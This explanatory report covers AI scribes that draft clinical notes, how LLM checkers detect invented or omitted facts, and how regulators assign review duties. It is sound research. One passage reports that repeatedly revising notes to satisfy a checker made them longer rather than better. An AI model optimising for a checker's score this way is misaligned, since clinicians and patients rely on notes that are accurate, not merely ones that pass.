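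Leaving a blank in a note is the equivalent of deferring. When a patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, one of the commercial scribes invented an aspirin allergy. An editor could instead write "Allergies: answer inaudible, please confirm". This is clearly better than a false allergy if the doctor fills in the answer. If she signs without doing so, or deletes the line to tidy the note, the next reader may assume that the patient has no allergies.

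No published study seems to have measured how often doctors complete such blanks correctly. An experiment could compare one blank line in an otherwise full section with an entirely blank section. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier study, on a wildlife conservation task, in which people saw either the AI's whole answer or nothing, and withholding wrong answers reduced the harm. A doctor might notice an empty examination section more easily than one blank line among ten. Until someone tests this, an editor could at least treat an unanswered question about allergies or doses as incomplete, though this would add another interruptive alert.

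## Checking drafts with a second model

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to find faults in text written by a model. It is fast enough to run on every note. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in health care, describes one built on OpenAI's o3-mini that scored a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. Its scores were close to the physicians' (an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

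A doctor who has to correct a document can make only limited use of an overall score. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), which had models answer 46 questions about discharge summaries, warns that a model can give a plausible completeness score yet disagree with the clinician about which items are present. Many checkers therefore examine one statement at a time.

### The basic procedure

The software first splits the draft into individual statements. For each one, it retrieves the most relevant passages from the transcript or the patient's record, and a language model decides whether those passages support the statement. Unsupported statements go to a person, or back to the drafting model for correction.

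Suppose the draft reads: "Cough for three days, no fever. Takes sertraline 50 mg daily. Lungs clear." The three sentences contain five statements.

| Statement | Evidence in the transcript | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The cough has lasted three days | "I've been coughing for three days" | Supported |
| The patient has no fever | "No temperature, I checked" | Supported |
| The patient takes sertraline | "I'm on sertraline, a hundred a day" | Supported |
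| The daily dose is 50 mg | "I'm on sertraline, a hundred a day" | Contradicted |
| The lungs are clear | None | Not addressed |

Splitting the second sentence shows that the drug is right and only the dose is wrong. The drafting model can correct the dose from the transcript, but the statement about the lungs has to go to the doctor, who may have examined the chest without speaking.

If the patient also mentioned a rash after taking penicillin and the draft left it out, the procedure would not detect the omission, because it checks only statements in the draft.

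Some systems repeat the cycle automatically. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a medical question-answering system that rewrites incorrect facts and checks them again, up to three times. This works only if the checker has identified the right problem. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), LLM judges and clinicians sometimes agreed that a chatbot's answer was incomplete but disagreed about what was missing. A model that rewrote the answer based on the judge's feedback could add unimportant details without fixing the dangerous omission.

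### VeriFact and MedVAL

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested statement-level checking on accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays. Physicians had written one account of each stay, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote another from the patient's notes. The same model then split the accounts into statements and compared each statement with facts retrieved from the patient's record. The best versions of this checker retrieved 50 facts per statement.

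In one example, the draft said doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes said the intubation was for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the statement "not supported". That label covers statements that the record contradicts or only partly supports, while "not addressed" covers those the record doesn't mention.

Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements for comparison. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. At that speed, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a 30-statement summary against a full hospital record.

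In the accounts written by Llama, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, measured on single claims. Chung and colleagues suggested that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts, but they compared the clinicians' figure for single claims with VeriFact's figure for whole sentences.

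The comparison also favours VeriFact because it measures VeriFact's agreement with a clinician consensus, but individual clinicians' agreement with each other. If two clinicians each label 94% of statements correctly, their errors are independent and there are only two possible labels, they will agree with each other on only about 89% of statements (0.94² + 0.06²). The results therefore suggest that VeriFact is roughly as good as one clinician at this task, but not clearly better.

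The journal version appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives VeriFact's agreement with clinicians as 93.2%, again compared with 88.5% between clinicians. According to the dataset's documentation, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the final version covers 13,070 statements, with the same number of patients as the earlier version, and adds newer judges, including models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The journal version updates the same study, so the higher agreement figure isn't independent confirmation.

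Overall agreement also makes a checker look better than it is, because most statements in a draft are correct. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), two psychiatric clinicians checked timelines that a model had extracted from patients' records, and only 3.96% of the events were wrong. A checker that approved everything would have agreed with them about 96% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.986 for agreement on correct events but only 0.669 on errors. If Gemini and the clinicians had each flagged 40 events in 1,000, a score of 0.669 would mean that only about 27 events were flagged by both.

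Clinicians disagree about which statements are wrong. In the VeriFact study, when at least one of the three clinicians labelled a statement in an account written by Llama "not supported", pairwise agreement fell to between 31% and 34%. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so these figures are about what we would see if nearly every such statement split them that way. A hospital has to decide what counts as an error before it can measure how well a checker finds errors.

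VeriFact did worse on text that physicians had written, agreeing with the consensus on 79.2% of single claims when the two negative labels were counted as one. The physicians had used sources that were not in the dataset, such as bedside conversations. Chung and colleagues expect agreement to fall in the same way if a clinician edits a model's draft before the check. This is a reason to run the checker on the draft before the clinician adds information that isn't in the record.

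A statement without support may therefore still be true. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) makes the same point about its own checks. VeriFact can also find support for a false statement, because it treats the record as correct. If someone copied an outdated diagnosis into five notes, the checker will find plenty of support for it.

*MedVAL* (2025) instead trained models specifically to check medical text. Its method, self-supervised distillation, trains a model on examples produced by other models, so physicians don't have to label them. On a subset of texts that several physicians had reviewed, the researchers found performance statistically non-inferior to a single expert's, meaning no worse by more than a set margin. They released a version with about four billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and call for prospective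 studies of whether it helps in real clinics.

### Omissions leave nothing to check

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a benchmark that measures how well LLM judges detect omissions. It contains 500 pairs of notes, each pairing a note that is complete by the benchmark's standard with a copy that has a single error. The researchers removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202.

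They measured paired discrimination, the chance that a judge scores the faulty note below its clean twin, with ties counting as half:

paired discrimination = P(faulty note scores lower) + ½ × P(tie)

The researchers tested eight versions of a judge built on an OpenAI model. The versions differed in whether the judge looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing ones, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

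The best version gave the note with the omission a lower score in 43% of pairs and the same score in 41%, which produces the 0.63. Even 0.63 overstates its practical value, because a clinic has only one note and no complete version to compare it with. When the judges flagged notes one at a time, the version that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the clean notes.

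A judge model from Google's Gemini family showed the same gap between added content and omissions. One version of that judge did better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, so single-note results depend partly on the model.

According to Fox and colleagues, the gap arises because a judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves no sentence to compare. They cite AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine in which models found insertions much more easily than deletions, even when given both documents. Putting placeholders where text had been deleted restored much of the lost performance. A note checker can't use that solution, because inserting a placeholder requires knowing where the omission is.

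### Listing the facts first

It helped to break "is anything missing?" into a series of answerable questions. A model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It then checks whether the note includes each one, such as the penicillin rash, the dose of sertraline, or the advice to return if breathing gets harder.

On the pairs that Fox and colleagues had set aside for testing, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. Giving it a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. The list therefore accounted for about 30% of the gain, and the separate verdicts accounted for the rest.

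Averaging those verdicts into a score loses much of the information. If a note should contain 38 facts and one is missing, its coverage score falls by less than three percentage points, even if the missing fact is a serious allergy. The researchers therefore flagged any note missing a fact graded as critical. In the same test, this caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while an average-score threshold with the same false-alarm rate caught 7.6%.

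They tested two methods. The first is a pipeline that lists the facts, grades their importance and checks them in separate steps. The second is a single prompt, written by prompt-optimisation software, that tells the model to do much the same in one answer. The prompt worked only when the model had room to reason. The table gives the results on the full evaluation set of 293 notes with an omission and 112 clean notes.

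| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 out of 10 |

The single prompt finds more errors and costs less, but a doctor who receives only a score of 9 has to search the whole note. The pipeline can identify the missing penicillin reaction, but it is poor at detecting invented or altered content, which needs a separate check.

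Both methods miss most omissions, and they almost always miss those where the omitted fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because a careful reader would still find the fact.

The thresholds also failed on notes from real products. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their census of commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the census had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms were probably real errors that the census had missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it caught 32.2% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the other notes. A hospital would need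 to set the threshold using its own notes and reset it whenever the scribe's software changes.

The evaluation risks being circular, because the researchers also built the benchmark by listing facts from the transcripts. They asked a physician to review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten, but was also one of the authors, so an independent test would be valuable.

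Clinicians can also write the list themselves. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) took this approach for summaries and had several models vote on whether each key fact was present. The models' vote agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. Having clinicians write the list makes sense for testing a product on a fixed set of cases, but a doctor who had to list the key facts of every visit would already have done much of the work of writing the note.

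### Accepting, revising or rerouting a draft

A checker can also identify which drafts need a better model. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues tested this in October (*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, 2026). They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to write notes and ran it on a single desktop-class machine. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 250 synthetic consultations, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the notes from both.

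A note had to meet four conditions to pass. At least 90% of its statements had to be free of likely fabrication, and it had to cover at least 90% of the key facts in the transcript. Its sections had to be consistent with each other; for example, the plan had to follow from the assessment. Finally, it could not contain any critical hallucinations. If a note failed, the model revised it and Claude checked it again, for up to three rounds in total. The software replaced only the sections that Claude had criticised, so the model's revisions could not damage the others.

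| Source of the note | Passed on first check | Passed within three rounds | Average coverage of key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.8% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.8% | 75.2% | 95.2% |
| Reference notes | 32.4% | Not revised | 82.5% |

The researchers then sent GPT-4.1 the 62 consultations that the small model had failed. The combined system produced an acceptable note for 249 of the 250 consultations, slightly more than GPT-4.1 did alone. GPT-4.1's provider had refused to process two transcripts about trauma and self-harm, and the small model handled both.

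The dataset included the reference notes as examples of good documentation, yet two thirds of them failed the completeness test. Claude was therefore applying a much stricter standard of completeness than the one used to write the notes. A pass means only that a note satisfies this checklist, not that it is as good as the reference.

The 98.4% and 32.4% are also not directly comparable, because GPT-4.1 could revise its notes in response to criticism and nobody revised the reference notes. On the first check, its notes passed 74.8% of the time. Part of GPT-4.1's lead in completeness came from marking information as missing when the transcript didn't contain it.

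The figure may be low because the reference notes leave out facts that the next clinician needs, or because the checklist includes details that a good clinician would omit. Clinicians would have to examine the missing facts to find out. The consultations were also synthetic, so the 32.4% does not estimate how many notes by working doctors would pass.

The standard is less strict about false statements. A note with 40 statements could pass with four likely fabrications if Claude considered none of them critical. In practice, the small model's accepted notes averaged 98.7% on this measure. All 13 critical hallucinations in its final notes were in rejected notes, but this follows from the rule that a note with a critical hallucination can't pass. An accepted note could still contain a dangerous error that Claude failed to recognise.

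Repeatedly revising a note to satisfy the checker can also make it worse for readers. The small model's notes became less similar to the reference notes with revision. Fatehi and colleagues attribute this to a completeness test that rewards listing more facts. A hospital that used such a test could end up with longer notes that all pass it.

The routing reduced spending on GPT-4.1 from $2.50 to $0.73 for the whole set, but checking cost more than writing in both arrangements. The transcripts still left the local machine because Claude ran on an outside server. A hospital that chooses a small model for privacy would need to run the checker locally too.

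### When the checker misunderstands the draft

A checker's mistake can also turn a correct draft into a dangerous one. Ekekezie (2026) studied this in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, using words whose meaning depends on when someone uses them. In one example, a patient takes 20 mg of a medicine, and the record has a field labelled "Previous Dose: 15 mg" from before an increase six weeks ago. The draft proposes raising the dose to 25 mg and returning to "the previous dose of 20 mg" if side effects occur.

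The draft is right, because 20 mg is the dose before the proposed change. A checker that relies on the field label may propose 15 mg instead. If the model reviewing that correction accepts it, the patient's fallback dose will be too low.

Ekekezie wrote ten such examples and prepared three versions of each. In one version the draft was right and the checker wrong, and in the other two the checker was right. Six models at various reasoning settings then judged whether the checker was correct. The study scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a model accepted correct criticism and rejected false criticism, so a model that always agreed with the checker would score 0.5.

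Models that had no part in writing the examples scored between 0.156 and 0.965. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 accepted the false correction every time and scored 0.156. It scored 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 even at a low setting, for about a twentieth of the cost per answer.

Some models identified the right meaning and then rejected it. In a similar example about software versions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that returning to the current version was the logical choice, but still accepted the false correction because the draft's wording didn't match the label.

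The wording of the feedback mattered too. When Ekekezie removed labels such as "hallucinations" from the checker's comments, GPT-5.2's score at the high setting rose by 0.115.

Ten synthetic examples about one word can't show how often such mistakes happen in practice. The high scores may also overstate the models' ability, because a model could get every example right by choosing the value labelled "current". The study still shows that adding a reviser doesn't guarantee that a pipeline will discard bad criticism. Developers can reduce this particular risk by having every stage write "the dose before today's change, 20 mg" instead of "the previous dose".

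### Whether machine checks help or lull the reviewer

A flag can direct a doctor to an error she would have missed, but she may also assume that unflagged text needs no checking. The most direct evidence on notes comes from the study by Bedi and colleagues, in which clinicians shown highlights marked somewhat more omissions but did not produce measurably better summaries.

A clean result from a checker should change a doctor's expectations very little. Suppose 15% of notes have an omission. If the single prompt performs as it did in the benchmark and doesn't flag a note, the chance that the note has an omission falls only to 10.6%:

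(0.15 × 0.631) ÷ (0.15 × 0.631 + 0.85 × 0.938) = 0.106

The chance falls to 12% for the pipeline. A doctor who skims a note because of a "no problems found" result would be relying on a very small difference.

We can also estimate how much complacency would cancel the benefit. Suppose a doctor finds half of the omissions on her own, as the clinicians in Bedi's study did with the source text beside them. The single prompt flags 36.9% of omissions. If she corrects all of those and reads the rest as carefully as before, she removes about 68%. If the lack of other flags reassures her and she finds only 21% of the remaining omissions, the total falls to 50%, the same as without the model. With the pipeline, which flags fewer omissions, the benefit disappears once she finds only 34% of the rest.

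Falls of this size are plausible. The English breast screening readers detected 45% fewer of the cancers that their software left unmarked. The same proportional fall would lower the doctor's detection rate from 50% to about 27%. That would more than cancel the pipeline's benefit and leave only a small part of the single prompt's. Reading a note is a different task from reading a mammogram, so the screening result suggests a risk but isn't a basis for predicting its size.

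Links to evidence may reduce the problem. Becker's Hospital Review reports that after its study of hospital summaries, NYU Langone linked every fact in a machine-written summary to the original note. But a link helps only if the passage behind it supports the whole statement. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models attached verbatim quotes to their clinical claims, and GPT-5 mini judged how well the quotes supported them. It rated 76% of GPT-5.4's claims as fully supported, but only 39% of Claude Opus 5's. Nearly all the remaining claims had partial support, which is easy to mistake for full support.

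The wording on the screen should therefore match what the software checked. If the software compared the draft's statements with the transcript but didn't look for omissions, "no contradictions found; missing information not checked" is more accurate than a green tick and the word "verified".

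## What regulators and professional bodies require before sign-off

Health authorities, privacy commissioners and medical regulators broadly agree that machine-written text remains a draft until a clinician has reviewed and approved it, but they give far less detail about how to do the review. A doctor who skims the note and relies on memory can claim to have met most of the published requirements, as can one who compares every dose with the transcript.

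### An analysis of 74 official documents

*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) compares 74 documents from governments, regulators and public health systems. Thirteen deal directly with AI scribes or machine-written notes. The other 61 cover subjects such as medical devices, procurement and public-sector AI, and Atiku used them only where their rules could plausibly apply to an AI scribe.

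The 13 documents agree most strongly that the text is a draft and that the clinician must check it. Few state how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect time for it. Even firm instructions, such as to "verify and validate" the text, don't specify whether the clinician should compare it with memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's record. The documents also seldom make clear what proof of the review a clinic should keep.

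Atiku calls this arrangement the "drafting fiction". Like a legal fiction, it is a convention that lets institutions assign responsibility, and the term doesn't imply deception. Institutions treat the text as provisional until the clinician approves it, and as the clinician's own record afterwards. If a draft gives the wrong dose of sertraline and the doctor signs without noticing, the doctor becomes responsible for the error. Atiku considers the convention useful but fragile, because it works only if clinicians have the time and tools to check the text properly.

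Atiku coded every document alone, so we don't know whether another reader would have classified them the same way. On rereading, Atiku withdrew 344 of the 714 original classifications, nearly half, which shows how much they depended on judgement. Each of the remaining 370 has a published extract that others can check.

The collection contains only English-language documents, and the search ended in May 2026. It also leaves out advice from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, because they don't regulate doctors. That advice may contain some of the missing practical detail.

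### What individual bodies ask for

The table compares five bodies. Atiku quotes the requirements of the four outside England.

| Body | Requirement | What it adds to a signature |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England | A safety case, a hazard log and monitoring; users approve every output | The organisation has to plan for errors before it starts |
| Ontario's privacy commissioner | Software flags unreviewed text and blocks its disclosure | Other staff can't act on a note that nobody has approved |
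| Shared Health Manitoba | A label such as "Generated by", with the scribe's name | Later readers know that software wrote the text |
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | The clinician remains responsible for the note's quality and accuracy | The clinician can't pass responsibility to the software |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | AI does not substitute for clinical judgement | The doctor's professional duties stay the same |

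The English requirements are the most detailed on safety. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its second version, tells hospitals and practices to appoint a clinical safety officer, write a safety case and keep a hazard log. The safety case is a documented argument that the product is safe enough to use in that hospital or practice. The hazard log lists what could go wrong and how the organisation will control each risk.

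NHS England mentions the hazard of a scribe recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. A practice might log this hazard, along with missing allergies and wrong doses, and name the doctor's review as the control for each. But NHS England also lists automation bias as a risk that organisations need to reduce. If a safety case relies on the doctor's review to control most hazards, and automation bias can weaken that review, the case is only as good as the evidence that doctors catch errors.

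NHS England rightly suggests asking suppliers whether users can see the transcript and how long the product keeps the audio, since clinicians need access to these sources to check a note against them. The guidance doesn't state when they should do so.

Ontario's commissioner addresses a different risk, that a pharmacist or nurse will act on a note before anyone has read it. Blocking disclosure of the note until it is approved prevents this, if the record system supports such a block. It does not prevent careless approval, which removes the flag just as careful approval does. *The Rise of AI Scribes*, by the law firm Aird & Berlis, describes the Ontario guidance, issued on 28 January 2026, as non-binding.

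Manitoba's label has a similar limit. A later doctor can see from it that an odd phrase may have come from the software, but not whether anyone checked the text. The province's medical regulator, a separate body, requires doctors to verify generated text before it enters the record and warns them about complacency.

The Australian commission is more specific than most about what to look for. It warns that a scribe can fabricate a diagnosis, add or omit treatment steps, or confuse "medication" with "mediation". The Australasian Institute of Digital Health asks clinicians to confirm that the note is "true, accurate, and complete", which is hard for a doctor who has only her memory to check it against.

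Privacy rules can make the check harder. NHS Scotland wants patient data from recorded sessions deleted automatically unless there is a legal or operational need to keep it. Manitoba tells adopters to set retention to 30 days, and one English hospital trust tells patients that the system deletes their information once the documentation is complete. Deletion makes sense because it may be "virtually impossible to de-identify" a voice recording, as Ontario's commissioner warns. But a patient in Manitoba who finds a false statement in the portal six weeks after a visit will probably be too late to have it compared with the recording.

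A product's approval can also go out of date. A testing centre in south-west England found errors in every scribe's summaries, and found that accuracy varied over time as suppliers updated their software. NHS England tells organisations to audit notes regularly and to analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Atiku found no consistent rule in the documents for how many errors should lead an organisation to escalate the problem.

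### When a summary becomes a medical device

A user can check a transcript against the conversation fairly easily, but a summary can change the meaning of what people said. If a patient says, "My chest gets tight on the stairs, but it's fine when I sit down," a transcriber writes that sentence, while a summariser might write "exertional angina". That is a diagnosis, and the next doctor may treat the patient based on it.

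According to NHS England, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose and level of functionality. Software that only produces easily verified transcripts is probably not a medical device, while software that uses generative AI to summarise them probably is. Clinical codes, letters that inform treatment, prompts suggesting what to do next, and any process that makes the output harder for the user to verify can also bring a product under device law.

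*AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, by Sinclair McAusland of the law firm Burges Salmon, also reports that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British device regulator, considers a transcriber a medical device if it produces summaries for a medical purpose.

The guidance is about scribes, but the same reasoning could apply to note revision. A program that only corrects spelling, such as changing "wreight" to "weight", resembles a transcriber because anyone can verify the change at a glance, while one that condenses two pages into a paragraph resembles a summariser.

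A product's regulatory classification can change after a hospital has bought it, for example if the vendor adds coding suggestions or a doctor types an instruction that makes the model propose a diagnosis. NHS England therefore expects suppliers to build in safeguards that keep the output within the intended use. A Welsh health board also warned that a hospital that signs a contract before the classification is settled could end up with a tool it can't use until the supplier obtains certification.

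Device status gives a regulator some power over the manufacturer, which has to monitor the product after sale, but it doesn't guarantee accurate notes. NHS England's supplier registry requires at least Class I registration with the MHRA. Class I is the lowest risk class, and its manufacturers generally declare their own conformity. NHS England checks only that suppliers' submissions are complete and endorses none of the products. NHS Scotland expects summarising scribes to be at least Class I and often Class II.

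### The American test of independent review

In the US, Congress has by law excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January.

Software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

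1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from the body.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the first condition, the FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as a device. A scribe in a consulting room also uses a microphone, but it isn't analysing the cough when it writes "cough for three days" because the patient said so.

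Of the requirements in American device law, the fourth condition comes closest to a standard for checking. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining what information the software uses, how they built and tested it, and how its recommendation applies to the particular patient. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't adequately disclose what it took from the record or which factors led to its advice. The software counts as a device because the professional can't review the basis for that advice.

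Suppose an AI scribe adds "consider starting lisinopril" to the plan. To follow the FDA's recommendations, the vendor could show the blood pressure readings and the guideline behind the suggestion, and point out that the record has no recent potassium result. The suggestion alone would give the doctor no supporting information to review.

The fourth condition concerns what the vendor designed the software to allow, so a product can meet it even if doctors never look at the evidence. The FDA does consider human behaviour when a decision is urgent. It describes automation bias as worse under time pressure, and doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. The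 guidance on time pressure is about urgent care, so it doesn't address a doctor who is rushed because she has 20 drafts to sign before going home.

Most note-writing may fall outside FDA device regulation. The FDA lists patient summaries, including discharge papers, among the functions that can be excluded from the definition of a device, so a summary that is probably a device in England may not be one in the United States. The agency also intends not to enforce device requirements against software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings with a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional reviews, revises and finalises the summary. Software that also analyses the image remains a device subject to FDA oversight.

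The FDA is now considering how to treat generative AI more broadly. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes the agency's proposal of 18 August 2026 in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The proposal would rank a function partly by how independently it acts, from offering information to acting without supervision, and partly by how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA notes that documentation tools might not be device functions. It invited comments until 19 October and did not change current policy.

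### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union puts more of the duty on the manufacturer. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

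These duties would answer part of Atiku's criticism, because they cover the conditions for a good review as well as who performs it. However, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and delayed the high-risk duties. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, they now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned, and from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education.

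Many AI scribes may not be subject to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act treats medical device software as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. European device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, but a scribe that its maker presents purely as a documentation tool might not need it.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. Functions intended only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience no longer count. This could help a vendor whose scribe is one part of a larger regulated product, but it matters less if the scribe is itself a medical device.

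The European Commission may now also limit particular duties under the Act where device law already gives equivalent protection, so the rules on oversight may eventually come from device law instead. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but now only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. A hospital could meet this duty with a short course on AI scribes, even if the doctors who took it became no better at finding errors.

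### State laws in California and Texas

In some American states, the legal requirements for using AI in health care depend on whether a licensed professional reviews its output. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

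California therefore doesn't require review, but it gives clinics a reason to do it, since many would rather not put an AI notice on every reply. The law doesn't define review, so a quick look may be enough to avoid the notice. In the planted-error study of portal messages, physicians sent some dangerous replies unedited. A California clinic could have sent the same replies without telling patients that AI wrote them, as long as a physician had read them first.

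AB 3030 covers communications with patients, so it clearly applies to a portal reply or a visit summary written for the patient. It is less clear that it applies to a clinical note that the patient later opens online.

Texas goes further, but its law covers a different activity, the use of AI for diagnosis. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes must review all records created with it, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and must tell patients that they use AI. Diagnostic purposes include recommending a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. The law therefore seems to cover an AI scribe that suggests alternative diagnoses, but it may not cover one that only writes down what the doctor said, even though that scribe's errors could do just as much harm.

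### Who answers for a missed error

Suppose a patient mentions a severe reaction to penicillin, the scribe leaves it out, and the doctor signs the note. A month later a colleague relies on the note and prescribes penicillin, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

A doctor who signs a note containing an AI system's mistake may have to answer for it to her medical regulator. The Medical Council of New Zealand states that a doctor's registration and practising certificate "cannot be transferred" to an AI system. She can't defend herself by showing that the software made the mistake, though she might argue that her review was reasonable in the circumstances. Without a defined standard, neither she nor the regulator can know in advance what counts as reasonable.

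The clinician's employer may have to compensate the patient. NHS England describes liability for AI products as complex and largely uncharted, with little case law. If nobody can establish which party is liable, or the supplier has too little insurance, responsibility can default to the hospital trust or practice. Its duty of care to patients is non-delegable, which means it can't transfer the duty by contract. The trust can still sue the supplier.

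How much a hospital recovers will depend partly on the contract. Ontario's commissioner warns buyers about vendors that disclaim use of their product in "high-risk contexts", because health care usually is one. A hospital that accepts such a clause may be buying a medical scribe whose vendor takes no responsibility for medical use. NHS England warns that an organisation may also take on liability by customising the product. For example, if a hospital writes a template with no heading for allergies and a note leaves them out, the supplier can argue that the hospital caused the omission.

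A doctor who uses a product without approval is in a worse position. The English testing centre reported that liability for a non-compliant scribe lies with the organisation that deploys it or with the individual user. A GP who runs an unapproved app on her own phone may therefore have no employer or supplier willing to share the cost.

### The case for clinician responsibility and its main weakness

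There are good reasons to hold the signing clinician responsible. She was at the visit, is trained to recognise a dangerous mistake, and can correct it before anyone relies on the note. The vendor can test the product but wasn't at the visit. Atiku accepts this reasoning and describes the check on the individual note as the point where people are most likely to prevent harm.

Clear responsibility also protects patients. If the doctor, hospital and vendor shared the duty to check the note, each might assume another had done it. Patients can reasonably expect a named person to take responsibility for their record.

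The objection is that regulators give clinicians this responsibility without making sure they can carry it out. In experiments, reviewers often missed errors even with the source in front of them, and careful checking can use up the time a scribe saves. Atiku argues that if clinicians have to rush their review, the fiction that the model only drafts the note turns from a safety measure into a way of assigning blame.

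In England, the objection applies more strongly to professional discipline than to financial liability. Under the rules NHS England describes, the trust may bear the cost of a claim, which gives it a financial reason to support careful review, but a disciplinary finding falls on the doctor alone. Even if a hospital expects doctors to approve 20 drafts in ten minutes, the medical regulator may still ask why a doctor didn't notice that a draft left out an allergy.

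Clinicians should still be responsible for their notes. A doctor who has ample time to read a note but signs it unread has failed in her duty. But a hospital that deletes the transcript, fills all the time saved with more patients and never measures errors has made failure likely, and it would be unfair to blame only the doctor for the result. It makes sense for the employer to answer for the schedule and retention settings, which it controls, and for the vendor to answer for the model and its updates.

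### Proposals for a verification standard and protected review time

Atiku proposes that future guidance define a reasonable standard of verification, including when a clinician should check a note against memory, the transcript, the audio or the structured fields of the record, or confirm it with the patient. The guidance would also define what evidence of the review to keep, without creating much more paperwork.

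A standard might, for example, let a doctor check the history of a simple cold from memory but require her to compare every new prescription with the order in the record. It could also have her ask the patient about any doubtful allergies. Rules like these would focus effort where errors are most dangerous, but would do less to reveal omissions.

Proof of review is harder to define. Software can record that a note was open for two minutes, but the doctor may have been on the phone during that time. The number of edits is also a poor measure of review. A hospital would learn more by comparing a few signed notes with their recordings, but this would require keeping some recordings longer than privacy officials might want.

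A written standard would also give the doctor a good legal defence if she followed it and still missed an error, but if she skipped a step, the patient's lawyer could easily show it. Doctors might therefore welcome a standard only if they were given enough time to meet it.

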